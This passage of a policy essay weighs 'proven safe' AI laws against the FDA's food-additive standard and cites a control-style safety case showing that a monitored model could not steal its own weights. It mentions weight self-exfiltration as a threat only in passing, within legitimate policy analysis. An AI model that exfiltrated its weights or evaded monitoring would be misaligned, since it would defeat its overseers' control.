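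Some supporters of "proven safe" rules would say that this reading is unfair. The FDA requires only a reasonable certainty of no harm from a food additive, and an AI law could likewise ask developers to demonstrate something specific. A developer might show, for example, that a particular model under particular monitoring couldn't steal its own weights. Korbak and colleagues sketched a control argument for claims of this kind, and a regulator could permit each use once a developer had established the claims for it. Such a law would probably allow some internal and specialised uses in late 2026. It would still keep a general-purpose model like Fable from the public, because customers can invent uses that no safety case covers.
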